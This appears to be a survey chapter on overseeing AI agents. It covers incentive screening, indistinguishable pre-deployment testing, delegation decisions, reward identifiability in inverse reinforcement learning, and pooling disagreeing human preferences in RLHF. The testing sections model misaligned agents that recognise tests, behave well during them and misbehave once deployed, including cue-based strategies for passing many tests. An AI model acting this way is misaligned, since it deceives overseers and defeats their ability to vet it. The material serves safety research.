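So far, the overseer has faced one agent whose response it could predict. If there are several kinds of agent, the overseer may want an incentive that only the trustworthy ones accept, but a single incentive can sort agents along only one dimension.

Suppose a reward must make up for two things before an agent will work honestly: the effort, and the gain it gives up by not cheating. For agent A these are worth 4 and 1, and for agent B they are worth 1 and 4. The overseer wants A, which has less to gain from cheating. But both agents will work honestly if the reward is above 5 and won't if it is lower, so no reward attracts one without the other. Trying many rewards would reveal only the sum of the two amounts, much as repeated tests in the previous section revealed only the product of ability and responsiveness.

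A second term in the offer can separate A and B. If the overseer provides tools that halve the effort, A needs a reward of at least 3 to work honestly and B needs at least 4.5, so a reward of 4 attracts honest work from A alone. The overseer has to know that the tools save effort without making cheating more tempting. Economists call the general problem multidimensional screening, and Rochet and Choné gave a well-known treatment of it in 1998.

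### Tests that the agent cannot tell from real use

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, studied an overseer who can neither restrict an agent's options nor punish it, but can test it before deciding whether to deploy it. A misaligned agent that can recognise a test will behave well until deployment and then do as it likes, so the tests are useless. Chen and colleagues therefore let the overseer erase the agent's memory between rounds and make the tests look exactly like real use.

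In their model, a misaligned agent gains R if it misbehaves in real use, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets 0 if the overseer never deploys it. What it does in tests has no direct effect on its payoff. There are N tests, and the overseer deploys the agent only if it behaves well in all of them. Since every round looks the same, the agent can only choose one probability p of behaving well in each. If p is 0 it never gets deployed, and if p is 1 it gets deployed but gains nothing it wants. Its expected payoff is pᴺ[R(1 − p) − p], which is highest at

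p = NR / ((N + 1)(R + 1)).

For R = 1, the agent behaves well in each round with probability 1/4 when there is one test, 1/3 when there are two and 5/12 when there are five. It passes every test with probability 1/4, 1/9 and about 1.3% respectively. Adding tests makes the agent more likely to behave well in each round but also gives it more chances to slip, and the net effect is always to lower its chance of passing them all. An agent with more to gain is harder to catch. If R = 9, it passes all five tests 24% of the time.

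The tests also improve the behaviour of any misaligned agent that passes, because it behaves well in real use with the same probability p as in the tests. To benefit fully from this, the overseer must commit to a rule and follow it even when breaking it would give a higher payoff at the time. Suppose good behaviour is worth 3 to the overseer, bad behaviour is worth −1, R is 3 and half of all agents are misaligned. Deploying only the aligned agents would give an average payoff of 1.5. With many tests, the overseer can instead announce that an agent must behave well in just under 75% of them. A misaligned agent will aim just above that threshold, so deploying it is worth about 2, and the overseer's average payoff rises to about 2.5.

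Without commitment, the overseer can't get more than 1.5. An agent that behaves well 70% of the time would fail the announced test but still be worth deploying, so the overseer would be tempted to deploy it. An agent that expected this would have no reason to behave. Yuan and Miller, in *Complement to the Tinbergen Rule*, show a similar problem in government policy, where the temptation to abandon an announced plan arises when there are fewer instruments than targets, but not when there are as many.

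Screening out misaligned agents, by contrast, needs no commitment if the overseer can erase memories. If the agent remembers earlier rounds, the overseer can still create doubt by randomising the number of tests, but this does need commitment. In the last possible round, the agent knows that it is in real use and misbehaves. Without commitment, an overseer who distrusts the agent will therefore refuse to deploy it in that round. The previous round then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies to it. Chen and colleagues prove that, without commitment, such tests leave the overseer no better off than deciding without any tests.

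### When the agent gets cues

Making tests identical to real use is hard, especially since current models can recognize when they are being tested. Chen and colleagues show that an overseer who can commit can still screen out nearly all misaligned agents with enough tests, even if the agents get cues about whether they are being tested or deployed. This requires every cue to keep appearing in tests with at least some minimum probability. A misaligned agent gains from deployment only if it misbehaves after some cue, and that cue will eventually appear in a test.

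The number of tests needed can be large. Suppose the agent gets a cue in each round that correctly distinguishes tests from real use 99% of the time, and R is 1. By their formulas, its best plan with 100 tests is to behave well when the cue indicates a test and misbehave otherwise. It passes all 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, compared with 1.3% for five tests without cues. A thousand tests would reduce this to about 0.2%.

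Some cues might appear only in real use, such as a payment that clears. In a variant of the model, the agent sometimes learns for certain whether a round is real and otherwise learns nothing. Screening still works with enough tests if the chance of recognising real use is below 1/(R + 1), which is one half for R = 1. Above that, it is worthwhile for the agent to behave well whenever it is unsure and misbehave only when it is certain, so more tests of the same kind will not catch it.

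The method also requires tasks that the overseer can simulate convincingly and grade accurately, and whose results matter to the agent only in real use. A mathematical proof is easy to grade, but a business plan whose outcome won't be known for years is not. Chen and colleagues leave aside what happens after a failed test. A misaligned agent may be less careful to behave well if it expects the overseer to replace it with another agent that shares its goals.

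### Deciding whether to delegate

An overseer who has run out of ways to change an agent's behaviour can still decide which tasks to give it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a choice under uncertainty about how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the overseer's, and which options and problems it can access (its reach).

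Delegating every possible decision to an agent requires a great deal of trust. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, if the range of possible decisions is rich enough, delegating them all makes sense only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would lead the overseer to adopt its preferences between actions. If the overseer would still disagree with even one of those preferences, delegating everything no longer makes sense, because the range includes a decision that depends on that disagreement.

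Delegating a particular kind of task is much less demanding. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob share beliefs and values, and each decides whether to open boxes that contain gains or losses. Alice has access to three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the third closed, so she averages 0.67 per box. Bob has access to those three and two more, with average payoffs of 2.5 and 5, so he averages 1.9. Alice should delegate to Bob even if he keeps 1 per box for himself, a simple form of misalignment, because she would still get 0.9 per box.

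Reach can also count against an agent. If Bob's wider access led to a loss of 200 in one case out of a hundred, his average would fall to about −0.1 before any fee, and Alice would do better alone. To see this, she needs to know only the combined effect of his accuracy, values and reach on her expected payoff, not each one separately. But that effect may depend heavily on rare cases that she has never observed. Herrmann and colleagues simulated an overseer who learns by trial and error whether delegation pays, and found that the overseer usually settled on the better option when payoffs varied little. They warn that this approach becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

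## Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour

Whether to delegate to an agent depends partly on its goals, which an overseer may hope to learn by watching it act. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward function that produced a policy. Rudolf Kalman posed a version of this problem for control systems in 1964. Copying the policy would be simpler, but the copy may fail once conditions change, because the agent may then act differently, as Lucas argued people do when economic policy changes. To predict how an agent will act in a new environment, the overseer needs to know its reward function.

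A perfect optimiser's behaviour reveals little about its rewards. An overseer can see which action the agent prefers in each state but not by how much, and a reward of zero for everything also fits the behaviour, because every action would then be equally good. Researchers therefore often study agents that randomise, choosing better actions more often. They usually assume a softmax rule, under which the odds of choosing one action over another depend on the difference in their long-run value.

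### What the policy leaves out

In an environment with S states and A actions, an overseer must infer SA unknown rewards, one for each action in each state. The policy gives A probabilities in each state, but these must add up to 1, so it supplies only S(A − 1) independent numbers, which is S fewer than the number of unknowns.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what is missing. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the agent expects from state s onwards, including a bonus for randomising whose weight is λ. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads:

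Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)V(s′).

The agent's best policy is then π(a | s) = e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)V(s′).

The overseer can observe π and T but not V, and we assume for now that they also know λ and γ. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function of the state. For every choice of its S values, the formula gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy, so these values are the S numbers the overseer is missing. If λ is unknown too, the overseer is missing one more, because doubling λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged.

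Economists have a similar result for models of people's decisions over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it partly to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and stresses that richer data from the same environment can't remove the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general states and actions, and shows that rewards for events that never occur can't be identified either.

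### A robot in three rooms

Consider a robot in a building with three rooms, A, B and C. At each step it can stay where it is or leave through a one-way door, from A to B, B to C or C to A. Let γ = 1/2 and λ = 1. The true reward function, R, pays 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else. The table compares R with another reward function, R′.

| Room | R: stay | R: leave | R′: stay | R′: leave |
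|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The two functions produce the same policy. R′ subtracts 2 from the reward for going from C to A and adds 4 to the reward for leaving A. If the robot leaves on the next step, that 4 is worth 2 when the robot enters A, so the two changes cancel. Waiting in A doesn't help, because the robot gets an extra 2 now and a later exit reward worth another 2 now, the same total as leaving at once. In the formula, R′ corresponds to raising V(A) by 4 and keeping V(B) and V(C) unchanged.

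There are six unknown rewards, and the policy provides three numbers. The reward functions that fit the policy form a three-dimensional set, so observing the policy is equivalent to having three independent linear equations for the six rewards. Observing a second policy, from an agent with the same rewards in a different environment, adds three more equations. The order condition now holds because there are six equations for six unknowns. But adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour in either environment, so the rank is at most five and the rank condition fails by one. This remaining ambiguity is usually harmless, as it is for the scores in the Bradley-Terry model.

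### When a second environment is enough

Suppose the overseer also watches a second robot that has the same rewards but ignores the future (γ = 0). Under R, it would leave room A half the time. Under R′, staying would be worth 2 and leaving 4, so it would leave 88% of the time. The overseer can therefore tell R from R′ by watching how often the second robot leaves.

The general condition concerns changes to the rewards that would go unnoticed in both environments. For a change to be invisible in each, there must be functions v and w such that

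v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)v(s′) = w(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a)w(s′)

for every state and action, where γ̃ and T̃ describe the second environment. If this forces v or w to be constant, Cao and colleagues show that the two policies identify the reward function up to a constant. In the three-room building, any two different discount rates are enough. The equations for staying make w a multiple of v, and those for leaving then require v to be the same in each room as in the next. The rank is five, the most it can be.

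A second discount rate does not always help. If the robot's action had no effect on which room it entered next, it would consider only immediate rewards, and its policy would be the same at every discount rate. Only three of the overseer's six equations would then be independent. Discount rates of 0.5 and 0.49 would cause a practical problem even in the original building, because the two policies would be so similar that small errors in measuring them would produce large errors in the inferred rewards. Cao and colleagues find that a second discount rate always suffices for one class of problems, those with linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward in one dimension.

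They also tested the method in a simulation with 10 states, 5 actions and randomly generated rewards. With one policy, at a discount rate of 0.95, their algorithm found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true ones. They had given the algorithm the exact policy, so a lack of data did not cause the difference. When they added a second policy, at a discount rate of 0.25, the algorithm consistently recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

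A deadline can replace the second environment. As the deadline approaches, an agent has less future to weigh against immediate rewards, so its policy changes, and each change can add equations. This requires the rewards to stay the same over time and the overseer to know what the final state is worth. The agent must also be able to reach every state, and its choice of actions must sufficiently affect how much time it spends in each. Seven steps are enough in one of Cao and colleagues' examples, which has three states.

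All these methods assume that the reward function stays the same while something else changes. The data can partly test this. The two policies in the three-room building supply six numbers, but the rank is only five, so some pairs of policies fit no common reward function. An overseer who found such a pair would know that an assumption was wrong. The larger simulation allows many more checks, because its policies supply 80 numbers for 49 identifiable quantities. But an agent that recognises a test could pursue a different goal during it. If the agent's rewards may differ in every environment, each new environment adds SA unknowns and only S(A − 1) equations, so the shortage of equations grows.

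### Assumptions about the reward

The overseer can also try to use only one environment by assuming that rewards depend only on the state. The three-room building then has three unknowns, and the policy's three numbers determine them up to a constant. This assumption is testable too, because it requires the log-odds of leaving rather than staying to add up to zero across the three rooms. For the robot above they add up to −1, so the assumption fails. Even state-only rewards can be ambiguous. If an agent must alternate between two groups of rooms, adding c to the reward in one group and subtracting c/γ in the other has no effect on its choices.

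*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes different assumptions, including that the reward function is sparse (most rewards are zero). This assumption would favour R, which has one non-zero reward, over R′, which has four. That choice would be correct here, but as Koopmans and Reiersol warned, the overseer needs a better reason to assume sparsity than getting a single answer.

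### Which ambiguities are harmless

The change from R to R′ is potential shaping. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this preserves the best policies in every environment with discount rate γ. An overseer who only wants to train another robot for the same building can therefore use R′ in place of R.

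Suppose the doors are reversed, so that they lead from A to C, C to B and B to A. Under R, the true reward, a robot in C should go to B and stay there, which is worth 1 at the start. Under R′, leaving C gives an immediate reward of −2 and the rewards that follow are worth only 1, so the best plan is to stay in C forever, which earns nothing under R. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, because shaping would subtract 2 when the robot arrives in A, whereas R′ subtracts 2 when it leaves C. In the original building the two always happened together, so the robot's behaviour could not show which one mattered.

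Skalse and colleagues call this second kind of ambiguity S′-redistribution, which includes any change to the rewards for particular next states that preserves the average reward for each action. They prove that a softmax policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. If the new environment's transition probabilities differ in enough places, the learned rewards there could be almost anything because of redistribution alone.

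Skalse and colleagues compare data sources by the changes to the reward function that each one misses. A source is less ambiguous than another if it misses only some of the changes that the other misses. For example, softmax policies are less ambiguous than perfectly optimal ones because they also show how much better one action is than another. If two sources each detect something that the other misses, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. But most of the sources they studied miss similar changes within a single environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments. They also find that most sources are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the original environment, though some comparisons by human raters are not.

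The choice of environment matters as well as the number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grid worlds with different layouts. Rewards learned in the first work in both, but rewards learned only in the second can fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback. An overseer with time for one environment should choose the one whose possible routes distinguish between more rewards.

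When an overseer cannot recover the true reward function exactly, it can still look for one that produces approximately the same responses. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes this approach with agents that respond to one another, and finds that data from a single fixed pair of policies may not be enough even for this.

### People who change their minds

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows how the agent's rewards lead to its behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call this assumed relationship a behavioural model and analyse how wrong it can be before it leads to false conclusions about the rewards. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which inaccurate models led to large errors that shrank as the models improved.

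Most methods assume exponential discounting, where a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with weights such as 1/(1 + t), describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30, while going home is worth 0. At the outset, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person prefers to join. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they prefer to go home.

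A second person enjoys buying the membership (1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no later benefit from it. Buying is worth 1 to both people at the outset, and exercising is worth −1 to both at the gym. If both follow the softmax rule with λ = 1 and expect to stick to their plans, each joins with probability 73% and then exercises with probability 27%. Yet by their own initial judgement, the first person should exercise after joining and the second should go home. An assistant could not determine from their behaviour alone which of them to encourage to exercise.

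This problem would not arise with exponential discounting, because the choice at the gym would show which plan had been better from the start. Exponential discounting is the only form that never causes such reversals. Skalse and Abate prove that for other forms, behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy. This ambiguity is more serious than the one in the three-room building, because it affects what the overseer should do even when the environment stays the same.

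### When the agent's rationality is unknown

People also forget things, misjudge probabilities and make plans they can't carry out. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore treats the whole link between rewards and behaviour, called a planner, as unknown. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy p(R), so it contains all of a person's skill and biases. The overseer observes a policy π and wants to find the pair (p, R) that produced it.

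If any planner is possible, observing the policy doesn't rule out any reward function. Suppose the robot always takes the same action whenever it is in a given room. With two actions in each of the three rooms, there are 2³ = 8 possible policies. Suppose also that the overseer considers only two reward functions, R and −R. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 planners and 128 pairs of a planner and a reward function. Of these, 16 pairs produce the observed policy, eight with R and eight with −R, so the overseer has learned nothing about which reward function is right.

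Some of the pairs that fit are very simple:

- The planner ignores the reward function and always follows π. All rewards are zero.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the rewards in the previous pair have their signs reversed.

A more troubling alternative reverses both parts of the true pair, the person's goal and how they pursue it. A person who competently pursues R behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and is systematically wrong about how to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does, it would fall short under some of the possible reward functions by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy and reward function.

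Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the overseer knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing more environments does not solve this problem. A second environment helped earlier because the softmax rule was the same in both.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits is enough to compute the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any one of the three pairs listed above, so those three are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. A reasonable account of a person, by contrast, has to specify which behaviour is biased and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would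 pay for various goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Complexity measures that include running time don't solve the problem either. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the rewards does not help, because each of the three simple pairs has a trivial planner or trivial rewards.

Critics have questioned whether the true pair is more complicated than the alternatives. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by representing a person's goals and how they pursue them, in which case the true pair would be about as simple as any other. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments against this possibility and call their claim about the true pair a conjecture.

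This objection does not help with the reversed pair. Reversing the signs of both parts takes only a few extra symbols, and doing it again restores the original, so the two descriptions must have nearly the same length. A preference for short programs might favour one by a small margin, but that margin would depend on the programming language, and the favoured description needn't be the right one.

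Another objection is that the argument would also undermine physics, since one could put the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. But someone who could predict the result of every possible experiment would have little left to learn from separating laws from initial conditions, whereas someone who could predict everything a person would do might still not know how to help them.

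### Adding assumptions and other signals

The overseer therefore needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about the planner or the rewards that observation alone can't justify. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic case. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for an algorithm to learn to tell them apart. It can then learn much more from psychology papers and fiction, which it could otherwise treat only as more human behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic case, the categories are too entangled for a few examples to separate. A bias like the one in the chocolate experiment may closely resemble a matter of taste, so the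 algorithm would make large mistakes whenever it went beyond its examples. A more intelligent algorithm would not fix this, because the problem is in the categories themselves.

In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. A person might watch television every evening but approve of a plan to exercise. If both reflect the same preferences but have different biases, the disagreement is evidence of bias. Approval provides more data, but how it relates to preferences is another unknown. People may approve of exercise only because it sounds respectable, so Martin expected the method to reduce the number of labels needed but not to eliminate them.

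Another possibility is to look inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both explain her choice.

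If Alice were a computer program, its code could show whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour, and whether it called when it expected to win or to lose. This would distinguish the two explanations, provided that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represented that. It is much harder to establish what the parts of a human brain represent.

### Beliefs and preferences

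Alice's choice is ambiguous even though she acts rationally in both cases, because her beliefs and her preferences are both unknown. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) finds the same difficulty in a model of experts who can put effort into learning more before they decide. A minister who often chooses one of two climate policies may have started out believing that it was probably right, or she may gain from choosing it whether it is right or not. In the model, an observer who sees only how often the expert makes each choice can't determine both her beliefs and her preferences.

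Different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choice. Suppose an agent values a gamble at pu, where p is the probability it assigns to winning and u is how much it values the prize. If it is indifferent between the gamble and a sure reward it values at 2, then pu = 2. It might think it has a 20% chance of winning a prize it values at 10, or a 50% chance of winning one it values at 4, and repeating the offer would not show which.

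The overseer can separate p, the agent's probability of winning, from u, the value it places on the prize, by offering the same prize on the toss of a fair coin. If the agent is indifferent between this gamble and a sure reward of 5, then u/2 = 5, so the prize is worth 10 and the agent's original probability was 20%. This works only if the agent believes that the coin is fair and values the prize equally in both gambles. If the agent thought the coin gave it a 40% chance of winning, it would have to value the prize at 12.5 to give the same answer, and the overseer would misjudge both its beliefs and its preferences.

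## Learning one reward from anonymous people who disagree

Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts with one agent and one reward function. RLHF usually pools comparisons from many people, often without recording who made which, and fits a single reward function to all of them. Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers, X and Y, and half choose each. The split has several possible explanations. If everyone is unsure and would choose differently from one day to the next, a developer might treat it as noise. If two camps of 500 are each certain, the developer might offer personalised answers. If nobody has a preference and people choose only because the form requires it, the developer might ask a better question.

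### Three unknowns behind one percentage

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe each comparison with three unknowns, counting a choice of X as 1 and a choice of Y as −1:

- The average direction, μ, is the average choice. It is 1 if everyone always chooses X and 0 if the choices split evenly.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance between people's own average choices. It is 0 if everyone has the same tendency and 1 if two equal camps always choose opposite answers.
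- The share with no preference, α, is how often people would decline to choose if the form let them.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that people with no preference pick each option with probability 1/2 when the form requires a choice. The share of choices that go to X is then (1 + μ)/2, whatever τ and α are. Even with unlimited labels, the overseer can therefore identify only μ and bound the other two unknowns by α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

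For a 50-50 split, μ is 0 and the region is a triangle whose corners are the three explanations above: α and τ both 0, τ = 1, and α = 1. A 70-30 split narrows the region only a little, since up to 60% of people may still have no preference and persistent disagreement can be anything from 0 to 0.84. It is also generous to assume that people with no preference choose by a fair coin flip, because if they tended to pick the longer answer, even μ would be ambiguous.

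### Asking twice and accepting no answer

Asking the same person twice adds a second equation. The rate at which two different raters disagree minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with themselves equals τ/2. Suppose different raters disagree 50% of the time and a rater asked twice changes their answer 10% of the time. Then τ = 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8. Since α + τ can't exceed 1 for an even split, at most 20% of raters can lack a preference.

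Two different populations fit these numbers. In one, 80% of people belong to two camps and always choose their own side, while the other 20% choose at random. In the other, everybody has a preference and chooses their own side about 95% of the time. A "no preference" button would distinguish them, because it would receive 20% of the answers in the first population and none in the second. Repeats identify τ and the button identifies α, so using both identifies all three unknowns.

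Repeating a question works only if raters don't answer from memory the second time. If everyone were unsure but half of them remembered their first answer and repeated it, the same-rater disagreement would fall from 50% to 25%, and the overseer would infer that τ is 0.5 when it is actually 0. The button has a similar weakness, since some people may press it to avoid a difficult question.

Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated raters. They created three kinds of question with the same split of choices. The right response was to treat the disagreement as noise for the first kind, personalise for the second and ask again for the third. A rule that used single labels did little better than chance. Repeats alone and the button alone each confused two of the three kinds, but using both reliably separated all three. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that people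 behave like the simulated raters. The method also needs a fair amount of data for each question. With 64 repeated pairs, the margin of error around a τ of 0.8 would be about 0.15.

### An average that the labels do not determine

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons, however many are collected, can't in general determine which answers have the highest average reward. This matters even to a developer who only wants the model to give those answers and doesn't care why people disagree.

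For example, everyone in a united group might prefer X to Y by 0.67 on the Bradley-Terry scale, while in a divided group 75% prefer X by 2 and 25% prefer Y by 8. X gets 66% of the choices in both groups, but the average preference favours X by 0.67 in the united group and Y by 0.5 in the divided one.

The average depends on the debatable assumption that people who choose more consistently feel more strongly. On this scale, "by 2" means that a person chooses X 88% of the time, so somebody who always picks the answer with British spelling would count as caring a great deal about it. Shirali and colleagues also describe how to combine people's rewards as a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

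Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, when raters compare randomly chosen pairs of answers, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count rather than average reward. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer, and the name comes from a voting rule that works the same way. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

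Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally large groups rate summaries of different lengths. The last column is each summary's average win rate against the other two.

| Summary | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average reward | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

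Training on pooled labels favours the medium summary, which no group strongly wants and which has the lowest average reward. The margin is narrow here because raters don't always choose the summary they prefer. If they did, the medium summary would win two thirds of its comparisons.

The Borda count also depends on which answers the developer chooses to compare. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. Using 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, they found that such changes could alter the ranking for 20% of the questions and the top choice for 9%.

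The damage from pooling labels can be modest in practice. In one experiment, reward models based on Llama-3-8B were trained on labels from three simulated groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. The model trained on pooled labels agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for a model trained on labels that all three groups agreed on.

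### Linking labels to people

Asking each person to compare X and Y twice can distinguish the united group from the divided one, because a person's two answers would differ 45% of the time in the united group and 16% of the time in the divided one. But repeated comparisons are little help in measuring how strong a strong preference is. If the minority in the divided group preferred Y by 5 instead of 8, X would have the higher average, but the share choosing X would rise only from 66.1% to 66.2%, and the share of people whose two answers differ would rise only from 15.8% to 16.1%.

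Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate the variance of people's preferences, and then correct the fit for it. They approximate the share choosing X as σ(d) + ½σ″(d) × variance, where d is the average preference for X and σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. In a simulation with three groups, the correction moved the trained model from a compromise towards the answers with the highest average reward. The approximation fails when preferences are very spread out. For the divided group, it predicts that 92% of choices go to X, but the true figure is 66%.

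With more information about the raters, the developer can identify the average exactly. Suppose the developer gets a label from each of the three groups whenever it compares the long and medium summaries. The odds that all three choose long rather than that all three choose medium are e^(3 − 1 − 1), or about 2.7 to 1. The exponent is the sum of the groups' preferences, so dividing it by three gives the average, 0.33. But the groups agree only 9% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any method that trains the model directly on comparisons and reliably finds the best policy must discard every case of disagreement. Fitting a separate reward model for each group and averaging the results avoids discarding these cases but requires more training and storage.

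Developers can also collect more information from each rater, even if they can never contact that person again. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that two-way choices can make subpopulations impossible to separate without further structure, and therefore recommend feedback on three answers at a time. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pair then splits 50-50. The same happens if half rank them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y. Pairwise labels can't distinguish these two populations, but one full ranking from each person can, because Y is always in the middle in the first population and X is always in the middle in the second.

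Counting the unknowns explains why full rankings improve on pairwise comparisons. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, and the shares of people holding each ranking must add up to 1, which leaves five unknowns. Pairwise comparisons supply only three numbers, whereas full rankings supply all five. Even full rankings don't show how much better one answer is than another, unless the developer assumes a formula that connects strength of preference with consistency.

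### What response times add

Someone who prefers X by 5 and someone who prefers it by 8 will both choose it more than 99% of the time, but the second person will probably decide faster. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and response times together can identify the average preference, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice.

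The drift-diffusion model is a standard account of choice in psychology. When a person chooses between X and Y, their evidence starts at 0 and moves at random, with an average drift of v per unit of time, where v is how much more they value X than Y. They choose X if the evidence reaches a threshold b first, or Y if it reaches −b first. A higher threshold means more caution. The probability of choosing X is 1/(1 + e^(−2bv)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Choices alone therefore reveal only the product bv.

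*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) had already used response times to learn a reward function from fewer comparisons, but it assumed that everyone shares the same one. With a threshold of 1, a shared v equals the average choice divided by the average time. This formula fails when people differ. If half have v = 3 and half have v = −1, the true average is 1, but the formula gives 0.21, and choices alone give 0.12.

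Echenique and colleagues instead multiply each choice, 1 or −1, by a weight that depends on its response time t:

w(t) = Σ (cₖ²/t − 1)e^(−cₖ²/2t) / Σ (−1)ᵏcₖe^(−cₖ²/2t),

where cₖ = (2k + 1)b and both sums run over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For any person, the weighted choice averages exactly v. The average over everyone's weighted choices therefore equals the average preference, however people's preferences vary. No other smooth weight has this property.

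For fast choices, the weight is close to b/t − 1/b. The first term is the speed at which the evidence reached the threshold b, and the second allows for random movements that happened to speed it up. When b = 1, the weight is 3.0 at t = 0.25, 1.0 at t = 0.5, 0.16 at t = 1 and 0.004 at t = 2. Suppose one person chooses X at t = 0.25, two choose Y at t = 0.5 and one chooses Y at t = 1. The estimate is (3.0 − 1.0 − 1.0 − 0.16)/4, or about 0.2 in favour of X, although three of the four people chose Y.

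The overseer doesn't know the threshold, b, but can estimate it if everyone has the same one. Let L(λ) be the average of e^(−λt) over all the choices, where t is the time a choice took. When λ is large, only the fastest choices contribute much, and their speed depends mainly on how far away the threshold is. As λ grows, −log L(λ)/√(2λ) approaches b. Echenique and colleagues reduce the error by using two values of λ, with the formula (log L(λ) − log L(4λ))/√(2λ). For people with no preference and a threshold of 1, the simple formula gives 0.93 at λ = 50 and the improved one gives 1.00. Estimating the threshold needs more data than the rest of the method because so few choices are fast enough to affect the estimate.

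In simulations, the response-time method's error kept shrinking with more data, while the choice-only method's error levelled off. Echenique and colleagues also tested both methods on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and a larger one up to a year later. They estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged them and checked how closely each method recovered the direction of that average from anonymous choices. Both methods came close with 5,000 choices. The response-time method was about 4 degrees off and the choice-only method about 6 or 7. These were simple choices about money and delay, though, and standard datasets for training language models don't record response times.

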